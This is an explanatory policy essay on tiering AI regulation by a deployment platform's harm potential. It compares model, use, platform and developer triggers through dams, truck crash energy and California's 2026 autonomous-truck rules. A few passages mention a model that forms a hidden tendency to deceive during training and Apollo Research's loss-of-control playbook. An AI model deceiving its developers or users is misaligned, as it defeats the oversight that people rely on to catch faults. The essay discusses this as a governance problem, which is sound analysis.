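# Setting AI Oversight by the Harm Potential of Where a System Is Deployed

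## What it means to set oversight by place of deployment

Deployment-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) sets stricter rules for systems that could do more harm where they are deployed. Software that steers a freight truck or switches lines in a power grid would face stricter rules than software that manages the heating of one home. The main alternative bases the rules on what a system can do or how much computation its developer used to train it. Existing law mixes the two approaches, and the regulators of vehicles, medicines and nuclear plants had rules for dangerous products long before either existed.

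The Toronto company Waabi illustrates the difference. Waabi makes software that drives heavy trucks, and in January 2026 it announced that it would also supply at least 25,000 robotaxis to the ride-hailing company Uber. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, said of the two kinds of vehicle that "it will be the same model" (Kahn, *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber*, 2026). The company's own announcement uses the phrase "a shared brain" (Urtasun, *Waabi secures $1 Billion in new funding to lead Physical AI revolution*, 2026). The trucks are further along. By December they were hauling materials to a data centre site in West Texas alongside trucks with human drivers (Cole, *Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, 2026). There is some evidence that the software can transfer between vehicles. Waabi and Volvo reported in June that it had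 driven a new type of truck without retraining or new data (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking*, 2026). That test covered only trucks, though, and the claim that the same model will drive cars rests on Waabi's statement of its plans.

Suppose the same model drives a car and a fully loaded tractor-trailer, and in both it fails to detect stopped traffic ahead. The truck weighs roughly twenty times as much as the car, so at equal speed it hits with about twenty times the energy. A rule based only on the model would put both vehicles in one class, while a rule based on the place of deployment would separate them. California separated them for years by letting companies test driverless cars but barring autonomous trucks of 10,001 pounds or more.

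### Model, system, platform

The *model* is the trained AI before anyone builds it into a product or gives it a job. An *AI system* is the model together with the software, permissions and interface through which people use it. The *deployment platform* is the machine, network or institution through which the system acts on the world, such as a truck, a trading venue or a grid control room. The company that develops a system or puts it on the market is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is its *deployer*. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act and are defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. In the Texas case, Waabi is the provider, and a freight company that ran the trucks in its own business would be the deployer.

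*Capability* here means what a model can do, wherever it is deployed. Writers on AI policy often use the word more broadly. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists physical interaction with the environment as a capability, on the ground that only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps), counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, and concludes that systems with more capabilities are riskier and need stricter controls. But a model cannot move objects until an engineer connects it to hardware such as a robot arm, and it cannot change permissions on a computer until someone connects it to that computer. Much of what these works call capability therefore belongs to the system and the platform,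 and some of the disagreement between capability-based and deployment-based regulation is about how to classify the same facts.

Any rating of a platform has to account for what the AI system may do there, because the same institution can use AI for tasks with very different stakes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of two military systems, one that only scans and transliterates archival documents and one in active use for targeting.

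A *trigger* is the measurable fact, such as a vehicle's weight, that brings a model, system or company under a rule. A *tier* is a class of systems subject to the same duties.

### Harm potential and the precedent of dams

*Harm potential* is the worst harm that could plausibly follow if the system on a given platform failed or somebody misused it, not counting safeguards. Dam regulators in the United States use a similar measure, classing a dam by what would happen downstream if it gave way. Under the federal guidelines on the Dam Toolbox website, the class does not reflect the dam's present condition, and according to Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential*, guidance from that state's dam regulator, it does not indicate the likelihood of failure. A sound new dam above a town can therefore be in a higher class than a neglected one above empty pasture. In Hawaii's lowest class, regulators expect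 a failure to cause no deaths and only small losses, mostly to the owner's property.

A dam in a higher class must often have more spillway capacity and be inspected more frequently, according to a fact sheet from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2020).

The federal definitions also contain two limits that an AI regulator could borrow. The harm must be *probable*, meaning realistic, so the rating is not based on the worst scenario anyone can imagine. It must also be *incremental*, so regulators count only the harm that a dam's failure would add to what the same flood would cause anyway. For an AI system in a grid control room, regulators would leave out the damage a storm would have caused with human operators running the grid.

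Good maintenance cannot move a dam out of the high class. This may seem unfair to a careful operator, but the class only determines how much proof and inspection regulators require. Regulators consider safeguards at the next stage and call the remaining danger *residual risk*. If safeguards could lower the class, an operator could avoid inspection by claiming that its safeguards work, which is what inspectors are supposed to check.

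The analogy to dams is imperfect because a rating of an AI system's harm potential goes out of date much faster than a dam's. A dam stays where it is, and engineers can map the valley below it, but an AI system's reach can change overnight when someone grants it a new permission.

### Risk as probability times severity

Harm potential covers only the severity half of risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The more exact version, which Kaminski describes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), is a product: the likelihood of an event multiplied by the measurable harm it would cause. Since a system can do harm through its own failure or through somebody's misuse of it, the expected harm has two parts:

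expected harm = (probability of failure × severity of failure) + (probability of misuse × severity of misuse)

The platform a system is deployed on mostly affects how severe a failure is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in a high-stakes setting, but its consequences are likely to be worse. Some platforms also make a small error more likely to grow into a large one, and the *Playbook* singles out settings with high complexity and little time to respond.

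Capability affects other parts of the sum, and it can lower or raise the expected harm. More capable driving software crashes less often. If a truck crash does twenty times the harm of a car crash, but the truck's software crashes a fiftieth as often as the car's, the truck's expected harm is only 40% of the car's. But a more capable model also gives more help to someone who wants to do damage, which raises both the harm that person can do and their chance of success.

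The figures below are invented to show how the two measures can rank the same deployments differently. Each row counts one main route to harm over one year.

| Deployment | Route to harm | Probability | Loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak program in a grid control room | Failure: regional blackout | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 million |
| Strong model running one home | Failure: serious fire | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |
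| Strong model in a public chat service | Misuse: help with a major attack | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Weak model in the same chat service | Misuse: help with a major attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $10,000 |

The grid program is much weaker than the other of the first two systems, but its expected harm is 50,000 times as high. Its unreliability explains only part of the gap. If engineers made it as dependable as the strong model, its expected harm in the control room would still be $50,000 a year, five hundred times the figure for the home. Weak systems can also do serious harm that is not physical. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that even a logistic regression, a decades-old statistical formula, can produce severe discrimination when a lender or employer relies on it. A regulator who watched only the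 most capable models would miss such systems.

A chat window can do almost nothing by itself except put text on a screen, so a rating of the platform would place it near the bottom. Yet the chat service's expected harm is twice the control room's with a strong model and one five-hundredth of the control room's with a weak one. The platform doesn't cap the severity of harm because people use the answers elsewhere, such as in a laboratory or on another company's network, and the rating of the chat window doesn't cover those places.

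How much weight can such sums bear? Not a great deal. If the chance of misuse is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chat service and the control room tie, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of a rare attack that finely. The law offers little help. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has yet specified what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms. Kaminski adds a different worry, that multiplication favours harms that are easy to count, so that a blackout with a price attached can crowd out a loss of privacy or dignity. (The AI Act's word "combination" at least leaves room for judgement.)

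These difficulties are a fair argument for starting from harm potential, since it is usually easier to estimate how bad a truck crash or a blackout could get than how often a new kind of software will cause one. But harm potential is not enough on its own. The platform is a poor guide to misuse that extends beyond it. Capability is also an incomplete measure, because even a crude program can do harm if it controls a switch. The number of copies matters too. If 50,000 homes ran on the same model, they would together carry as much expected harm as the control room, although each home alone looks trivial.

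### Three ways of drawing tiers

Governments now decide which AI systems to regulate in three main ways. One is a *compute threshold*, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many different systems, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) traces this presumption to Article 51 of the AI Act. A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as Ansari (2026) records in *Beyond Training*. Ansari objects that such thresholds miss the capability that developers and users now add after training, by giving a model tools or letting it compute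 for longer when it answers.

A *use-based tier* groups systems by the purpose they serve. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Risk levels* that most applications, such as spam filters and computer games, carry no particular risk.

A *sector rule* comes from the regulator of one industry and covers AI along with everything else in that industry. Some sector rules are much stricter than anything in general AI law. Kaminski notes that US regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors ban general use by default and lift the ban only for products they judge safe enough.

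Of the three, sector rules come closest to tiers set by place of deployment, because an industry roughly describes a platform. Use-based tiers overlap with deployment-based tiers, since the AI Act's "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use, but a tier for "driving" would still include both the car and the truck. Compute thresholds, by design, do not depend on the platform.

The EU uses two of these methods at once. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model inside a grid operator's control software could therefore create duties for two companies, the model's provider because of what the model can do and the system's provider because of what the system is for. The rules based on capability also take some account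 of the platform. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers must also examine a model's tendencies and its *affordances*, the means of acting on the world that people give it, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

### The order of the work

A designer of tiers has to settle the following questions roughly in this order, because each answer narrows the next.

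1. **Name the harm.** Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advise policymakers to state the outcome they want before they choose one. A scheme against road deaths and a scheme against engineered pandemics will not share a trigger.
2. **Choose the trigger.** It can attach to the model, the use, the platform or the developer, but it must be something an official can measure. A truck's weight qualifies, and "dangerousness" does not.
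3. **Rate the platform.** The rating covers the worst plausible harm, with the system's permissions written down and its safeguards left out.
4. **Draw the tiers.** This includes deciding where a capability test must supplement the rating, as it must for the chat service.
5. **Attach duties.** Each duty should fall on the provider or the deployer, depending on which of them can actually carry it out. A freight company can inspect brakes but cannot retrain the model.
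6. **Deal with models that run in many places.** If one model drives both trucks and robotaxis, a fault that investigators find in a truck is also news about the cars, even though the cars sit in a lower tier.
7. **Check the result and revise it.** Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to change the metric as well as the number. A regulator that can only raise or lower a FLOP count has no remedy if training computation stops tracking the danger.

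## Choosing what triggers oversight: model, use, platform or developer

Once a legislature has named the harm it wants to prevent, it has to choose whether the model, its use, the platform or the developer should trigger oversight. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes whether to regulate models or their uses as the key debate in policy on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). It argues that regulation should mainly target the developer instead.

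### Four tests and three cases

A trigger for oversight should cover systems that are usually more dangerous than those it leaves out. Officials should be able to measure the trigger before anything goes wrong, and a company should be able to escape the rule only by becoming less dangerous. The duties should fall on someone who can act on the danger.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses a similar list and adds that outsiders should be able to verify the measurement. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves out this requirement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Few have published the audits it calls for, and outsiders can't tell which of those that haven't are breaking the law.

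These criteria often conflict because the facts that are easiest to measure tend to be poor guides to risk. Heim and Koessler propose using crude measures only to trigger light duties, such as a notice or a round of tests, and requiring a more exact measure before imposing anything expensive or irreversible. For a dam, height alone would justify sending an engineer but not ordering a new spillway.

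Three cases show how the triggers differ. In the first, a small program trained in an afternoon on a single computer controls a tower crane over a busy street. In the second, a very capable chatbot is open to everyone. In the third, a company uses its strongest model only internally, to write code, run experiments and watch the company's network for intruders.

### Triggers based on use

The basic argument for regulating use is that the same model can be dangerous in one job and harmless in another. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, give the example of a model that could serve as a public health chatbot, a legal adviser or an autonomous surveillance tool in a military operation. They argue that a small model in a sensitive job may do more harm than a huge one that stays in a research lab.

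One proposal would have regulators examine how well a model's training data fits its intended use. A model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and later adjustment can't fully correct the mismatch. Developers would disclose where their data came from and what it covers. A rating body would then say which uses a model suits, much as an industry board in the United States rates video games.

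Another argument is that creators cannot control how their models are used. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, says they can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He thinks making creators liable would leave the field to big businesses with well-funded legal teams. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in the outcome, compares models to hammers, because the law punishes an attacker without regulating how people make hammers. But governments do regulate how people make explosives, because punishment is a poor remedy after an explosion. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against regulating models until somebody shows that they are more like hammers than explosives.

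Dhar and Sedoc (2026) reach the same position from engineering in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They have spent several years building a system of AI agents that estimates what companies are worth. They consider hard guarantees from the technology itself practically impossible, so they want guardrails around its use. They may well be right about guarantees, but a hospital or a bank can't supply them either. It can only limit what a faulty model can access, so the argument becomes one about the platform.

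Rules on use can also cover much more than their supporters intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, other than small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a "material impact" on someone's access to things such as jobs, insurance or education. The bill also counted small choices leading up to a final decision. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that judges might reject this reading, but a company would have to decide what to write before any judge had ruled. They expect that some companies would not adopt AI, while others would leave every decision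 about it to senior management.

A use-based rule can easily cover the crane, provided that legislators listed lifting as a use, but the chatbot is very hard to cover. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that no one can count all the uses of such a tool, and that regulating them as they appear is a losing game of whac-a-mole (testimony on openparliament.ca). A provider asked to state the chatbot's purpose will name a harmless one, while a regulator that assumes the worst purpose will put every chatbot in the top tier.

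Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that a rule on use could cover some of what a company does with the in-house model, such as trading on financial markets. But they argue that a tendency to deceive would probably form during training, and that the people who later use the model can do little to detect it.

### Triggers based on the model

Harris's point is also the best reason to regulate the model. If a danger goes with the model into every use, dealing with it once, at the source, takes less work. Heim and Koessler add that a more capable model will probably have more users who rely on it more heavily, so its failures matter more. Among the possible measures, they favour training compute. A company can estimate it before training starts, a data centre can confirm it without seeing the code or the data, and a developer that reduces it usually ends up with a weaker model. That makes the measure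 fairly hard to game, although better algorithms gradually let everyone get more capability from less compute.

They make weaker claims for compute than critics of thresholds tend to assume. They call it a very crude proxy for risk and want it only as an initial filter, after which tests of a model's capabilities would decide which safeguards it needs. They also say that most requirements in a full framework for AI should not depend on compute. They want discrimination in hiring or education handled by rules at the point of use, and copyright and privacy rules applied to general-purpose models of any size. The crane program would use far too little compute to be caught by their filter. They acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and leave these partly to other rules.

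Ball and Ramakrishnan's most interesting objection is to using individual models as the trigger for oversight, whichever property of the model is measured. Suppose a company owns a very able agent that knows nothing secret about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, and the danger would come from connecting them. A hundred small models working together raise the same problem. It is also unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, since developers keep adjusting their models, combining them and giving them new tools. Legislators could name the dangerous property directly, such as a robust tendency to deceive people, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

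An essay in Fortune (2026) makes the related criticism that no examiner can test a model before release with every tool it may one day use, including tools not yet built. The essay recommends continuous evaluation under real conditions. Oversight in the United States also raises the constitutional question of whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

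A model trigger can still cover the public chatbot. It can also cover the in-house model, but only if the duties begin at training. If they begin at release, a company that never releases the model has no duties.

### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company, which avoids the question of what counts as a model. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a carmaker's budget for parking software would not. They offer the figure as an illustration, and legislators could change it or count only spending on compute.

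US law treats banks and drugs differently, and some proponents of regulating AI developers think those developers resemble banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. Some of the risks a developer poses also have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished algorithm, or an employee might sabotage systems the company relies on for safety.

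Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from disclosure, to appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, but they do not choose among them. They also show why reporting works better when it applies to the company rather than to each model. If a developer must report regularly on new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

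A company that spends $1.8 billion could try to escape oversight by dividing the work between two subsidiaries, so that each spends $900 million and falls below the threshold. Banking regulators already have tests of common control that would add the two together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such a trick to be obvious, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

The more serious weakness is that spending is only an indirect sign of danger. Smaller developers sometimes catch up, and Frazier and Reddie cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that smaller models can match larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that highly dangerous capabilities may one day spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies, beyond heavy spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

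Of the four triggers, the developer trigger suits the in-house model best, because the company may be the only party that knows the model exists. It covers the chatbot if a large developer made it. It deliberately excludes the crane because the proposal does not cover narrow systems built for one task.

### Triggers based on the platform

No author appears to fully defend the platform as the main trigger for oversight. The best case for it comes from safety regulation and from a few writers who partly defend it.

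The case for tying oversight to use begins with where harm happens. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and procedures. On that view, perfecting a crane's software isn't enough to make it safe, because the crew's training, the maintenance and the fence around the site also matter. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators look at the entire chain of risk in a use and reinforce the structural limits on harm. One such limit on a crane is the load limiter, and a good one works whichever AI model controls the crane. The Fortune essay points out that governments already regulate driving, medicine and the running of critical infrastructure as activities, and proposes thinking about AI the same way.

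In the crane example, the platform passes all four tests. The maximum load is on a plate fixed to the machine. An inspector can read it before anyone has picked an AI model, and it stays the same when new models come out. The owner can't lower the maximum load without lifting less. Somebody is already responsible for the site and can stop the crane.

But a rating can measure the wrong thing about a platform. In an analogy, Frazier and Reddie compare heavy Ford F-150 pickups, which careful drivers take through a narrow street at 10 mph, with a fleet of small Fiats that teenagers drive at 90 mph. A rating by weight would put the pickups higher. Yet a vehicle's energy grows with the square of its speed, so each Fiat carries about forty times the energy of a pickup, even if the pickup weighs twice as much. Adding speed and surroundings to the rating would fix this. Frazier and Reddie also note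 that both kinds of vehicle follow the same traffic laws and licensing standards. This is true because both are light; the driver of a loaded tractor-trailer needs a different licence.

The Knight essay warns against rating a structure on its own. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. A platform's rating must therefore account for the people who depend on it and the help they would have if it failed.

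Relying on the regulators of existing platforms also has critics. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to governing new technology through laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare the result to the shortcuts programmers take to ship software on time, which make later changes harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Their objection applies more strongly to chatbots than to cranes, because cranes already have rules written specifically for them.

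A platform trigger does not work for the chatbot, because the harm happens somewhere else. The in-house model is a borderline case. A company's own network is a platform whose permissions could be written down, and a model that guards it against intruders has a good deal of power there. But a regulator would normally know there was anything to rate only if the company disclosed it.

### Leicht's objection to product-style rules

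Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, rejects rules that judge AI by its effects in one domain at a time, a category that includes platform rules. Leicht accepts that such rules work when a new product resembles an old one, so that a regulator can ask whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but argues that they work badly for a technology that changes many things at once. The same model can tutor children and help criminals, and the abilities behind the two are hard to separate. Officials who deal with scams want fewer scams, biosecurity experts want less help with pathogens, unions want to protect jobs, and hardly anyone lobbies for the benefits. Leicht sees the result in the EU AI Act, where general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements can all apply to one system.

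Engineers may not be able to separate a model's abilities, but they can restrict what it is permitted to do in each setting. A regulator can require a second safety system on cranes without affecting children who use the same model as a tutor, whereas a restriction on the model itself would affect both uses. The more uses a technology has, the stronger the reason to place requirements only on the dangerous ones. A public chatbot is different because pupils and criminals use the same interface. Somebody has to weigh the benefit to pupils against the risk from criminals, and a platform regulator has neither the information nor the mandate to do it.

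Leicht's argument also shows that harm potential, as a measure, leaves out benefits. Regulators can still consider benefits when they choose which duties to impose, as medicines regulators do when they approve a drug with serious side effects for a deadly disease. But medicines regulators weigh harm and benefit to the same group of patients. No sector regulator could sensibly weigh faster research in one field against more fraud in another, so a legislature would have to do it.

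Leicht also argues that harm can build up from products that are each fairly innocuous. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it. Regulators could count deployments as well as rate them, which would help with 50,000 homes that share a model. Counting would not have helped with phones, because nobody knew what to look for. Leicht would instead aim policy at the inputs to AI, such as the companies that build models and control over data and compute, and accepts that this would allow some preventable harm in the near term. I doubt this would have worked better for phones, because oversight of a phone maker's research budget is unlikely to have revealed an effect on teenagers.

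The objections about autonomy and internal use are harder to answer. Leicht expects some agents to act for many people at once, or for nobody in particular, so that neither user nor developer is clearly responsible. A crane or a power station still has an operator who gave the agent access, but there may be no such person to hold to account when an agent moves between platforms. Product rules also do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. A platform rule could apply, but only with the company's cooperation, which is the main reason to keep a developer trigger as well.

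### Which triggers fit together

The table uses the best-known measure for each trigger: stated purpose for use, training compute for the model, and research spending for the developer. For the platform, it uses the harm potential of the machine or institution where the system is deployed.

| Trigger | Tracks harm | Measurable beforehand | Hard to game | Falls on someone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
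| Use | Well for single-purpose systems, badly for general ones | Only where the purpose is fixed | No, a provider can reword the purpose | Partly: a deployer can change the use but not the model |
| Model | Roughly, for misuse and other large-scale harm | Yes, by estimate before training | Fairly, until algorithms improve | Yes for faults in the model, no for faults on site |
| Developer | Indirectly | Yes, from budgets | Fairly, with tests of common control | Yes for training, security and in-house use |
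| Platform | Well for failures on site, badly for harm elsewhere | Yes for machines, less so for permissions | Yes for machines, less so for software | Yes, the operator can limit or stop the system |

No single trigger covers the crane, the chatbot and the in-house model, so a scheme needs at least two, and how legislators combine them matters a great deal. A rule for any system on a dangerous platform *or* from a large developer would cover the crane because of its platform and the other two because of their developers. Joining the triggers with *and* would exempt the crane, because a small firm wrote its program, and the chatbot, because its platform is harmless. Legislators could easily mistake an "and" rule for a moderate compromise, but it would exempt most of what either side was worried about.

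The "or" version is coherent because the two triggers address different dangers and give duties to different companies. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) similarly argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage risk alone. To avoid the accumulation of duties that Leicht describes, each duty should have only one trigger, so that the developer is responsible for testing the model for knowledge of pathogens and the crane's owner for inspecting the fence.

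Triggers can also work in sequence. Heim and Koessler would use compute to determine who must run capability tests, then use the test results to determine which safeguards follow. Frazier and Reddie would also keep compute as a prompt for a closer look at training data and intended use. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid in which one sufficiently large model brings the developer's whole business under the rules. This would cover stolen algorithms and sabotage, but it would still face the difficulties of measuring compute.

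Two other combinations make little sense. One assigns a general-purpose chatbot to a use-based tier according to the worst thing anyone might do with it, which would put all such chatbots in the same tier. The other exempts a deployer from platform duties because the model passed its tests, even though those tests did not include the platform, such as a crane.

Platform and developer triggers together would still miss a small company that cheaply trains a dangerous model and gives it away. The company doesn't operate a high-risk platform, such as a crane, or have a billion-dollar budget. Only a trigger based on the model itself would cover it.

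## Rating a physical platform: freight trucks and cars

Once a legislature decides that the platform should trigger some duties, someone has to rate each platform. Road vehicles are among the easiest to rate because a truck's maximum weight is listed on a plate, its speed can be readily measured, and governments have counted road deaths for decades. The EU AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to existing approval law, so the most detailed recent example comes from California, which adopted different requirements for autonomous trucks and cars in April 2026.

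### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers already have a method for rating how dangerous a fault would be. ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covered only passenger cars when it appeared in 2011. The 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Engineers take a function such as braking, list the ways it could malfunction, and consider each malfunction in a particular driving situation. They then give that combination three scores:

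- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that people may well not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (the situation hardly ever occurs) to E4 (it takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) through C2 (at least 90% could) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

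The total determines how rigorously engineers must develop the system. A total of 10 requires the strictest level, D, while 9 requires C, 8 B and 7 A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality control. A sudden loss of braking on a highway scores S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10. A fault that lets a car creep forward while parking might score S1, E3 and C1, for a total of 5.

As with dams, engineers leave out the system's own safeguards when they make this rating. But they count the driver's ability to correct a fault, which matters a great deal for autonomous vehicles. Suppose a fault could kill people on an ordinary highway, but nearly every driver could correct it by braking. The fault scores S3, E4 and C1, which puts it at level B. If nobody is in the driver's seat and other road users can't get out of the way, controllability becomes C3 and the same fault moves to level D. Regulators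 therefore have a good reason to treat a vehicle differently when it has a safety driver.

The standard is much less useful for separating trucks from cars. Its severity scale rates how badly people are hurt, with no higher score for hurting more of them. Failing to brake on a highway can kill someone whether the vehicle is a car or a truck, so both get the top score, S3. If Waabi puts the same driving model in a truck and a robotaxi, the worst braking fault would be at level D in both. That makes sense for an engineer deciding how carefully to build a brake controller, because both vehicles need the most care possible. A regulator who wants to put them in different tiers needs another measure.

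ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions. A driving model may misclassify a stopped trailer as an overhead sign even when every part works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of failure.

### What twenty times the energy means

The obvious extra measure is kinetic energy, E = ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed. An 1,800 kg car travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) has 0.76 megajoules (MJ) of kinetic energy. A loaded truck of 36,000 kg, close to the usual US limit of 80,000 pounds, has 15 MJ at the same speed, twenty times as much.

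In a single collision, the truck does more damage than a car, but not twenty times more. Suppose each vehicle hits a stationary 1,800 kg car without braking, and the two then move on together. If a car hits it, both end up at 14.5 metres per second and the crash absorbs 0.38 MJ. If the truck hits it, both end up at 27.6 metres per second and the crash absorbs 0.72 MJ. The truck crash therefore has about twice the energy available to damage metal and people, and the people in the stationary car undergo almost twice the change in speed, which may well be the difference between a bad injury and death.

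The rest of the energy stays with the truck, which has lost about 5% of its speed. If the software still hasn't detected the traffic, the truck hits the next car almost as hard. By the same arithmetic, and ignoring friction, it would still be moving at 19 metres per second (43 mph) after pushing ten cars along. The factor of twenty is therefore a poor guide to an average crash, but it is more useful for rating harm potential, which depends on the worst crash.

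Speed limits change the ratio. California limits trucks with three or more axles to 55 mph. At that speed the loaded truck carries 10.9 MJ of kinetic energy, about fourteen times as much as the car at 65 mph. Whether a rating should count the lower speed depends on what enforces it. A mechanical limiter that the driving software can't override is part of the platform, while code that keeps the truck to the posted limit is a safeguard.

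### What the crash records show

The gap appears much smaller in the crash records of human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 40,901 deaths on US roads in 2023, or 1.26 per 100 million miles, and estimated a rate of about 1.2 for 2024. Crashes involving large trucks, which NHTSA defines as those above 10,000 pounds, killed 5,472 people in 2023. That was 13% of all road deaths, while large trucks accounted for roughly a tenth of all miles driven. The rate for large trucks was therefore about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third higher than the average for all vehicles.

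Part of the reason is that long-haul trucks do about half of their driving on interstate highways, which have no pedestrians or cross-traffic and fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Truck drivers also hold special licences and work under limits on their hours. The figures count every fatal crash that involved a truck, whoever caused it.

It is also sensible to measure deaths per vehicle. A long-haul truck can cover 100,000 miles in a year, while a typical private car covers about 12,000. At the rates above, each truck would be involved in about twelve times as many deaths a year as each car. A regulator who licenses vehicles one at a time might care more about this figure than about the rate per mile.

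About 70% of the people who die in large-truck crashes are in other vehicles, and fewer than 20% are in the truck. Driverless trucks with nobody on board would prevent most deaths inside trucks even if they crashed just as often. But almost all the remaining risk would fall on people who had no say in whether the trucks were on the road, whereas robotaxi passengers choose to ride.

These records describe trucks with trained human drivers, so a regulator can't use them to predict how often new software will crash. They are more useful as a benchmark for the software than as a rating of the platform. Energy is a better basis for rating the platform because it doesn't depend on who or what is driving.

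### California's rules of April 2026

Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred autonomous vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more from public roads. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off the roads, and that the DMV had since been working on rules to lift its own restriction. The department announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026).

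A company now goes through up to three phases: testing with a driver in the seat, testing without one, and applying to deploy the vehicles commercially. Before testing without a driver, it must drive a minimum distance in autonomous mode with one. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets this minimum at 50,000 miles for most vehicles and 500,000 for heavy-duty ones, a class that covers vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more used mainly to carry property. Low-speed vehicles, which can exceed 20 mph but not 25 mph, need only 10,000 miles.

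Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of their 500,000 required test miles outside California if they send the state the same reports it requires for testing in California. They must drive the other 100,000 in California, within the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designed the system. Car companies must drive all their required miles in California. The total requirement for trucks is therefore ten times that for cars, but the in-state requirement is only twice as high.

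| Vehicle | Energy at top speed | Miles before driverless testing | Minimum in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle, 1,800 kg, 25 mph | 0.11 MJ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Car, 1,800 kg, 65 mph | 0.76 MJ | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Delivery van, 10,001 lb, 65 mph | 1.9 MJ | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Loaded truck, 36,000 kg, 65 mph | 15 MJ | 500,000 | 100,000 |

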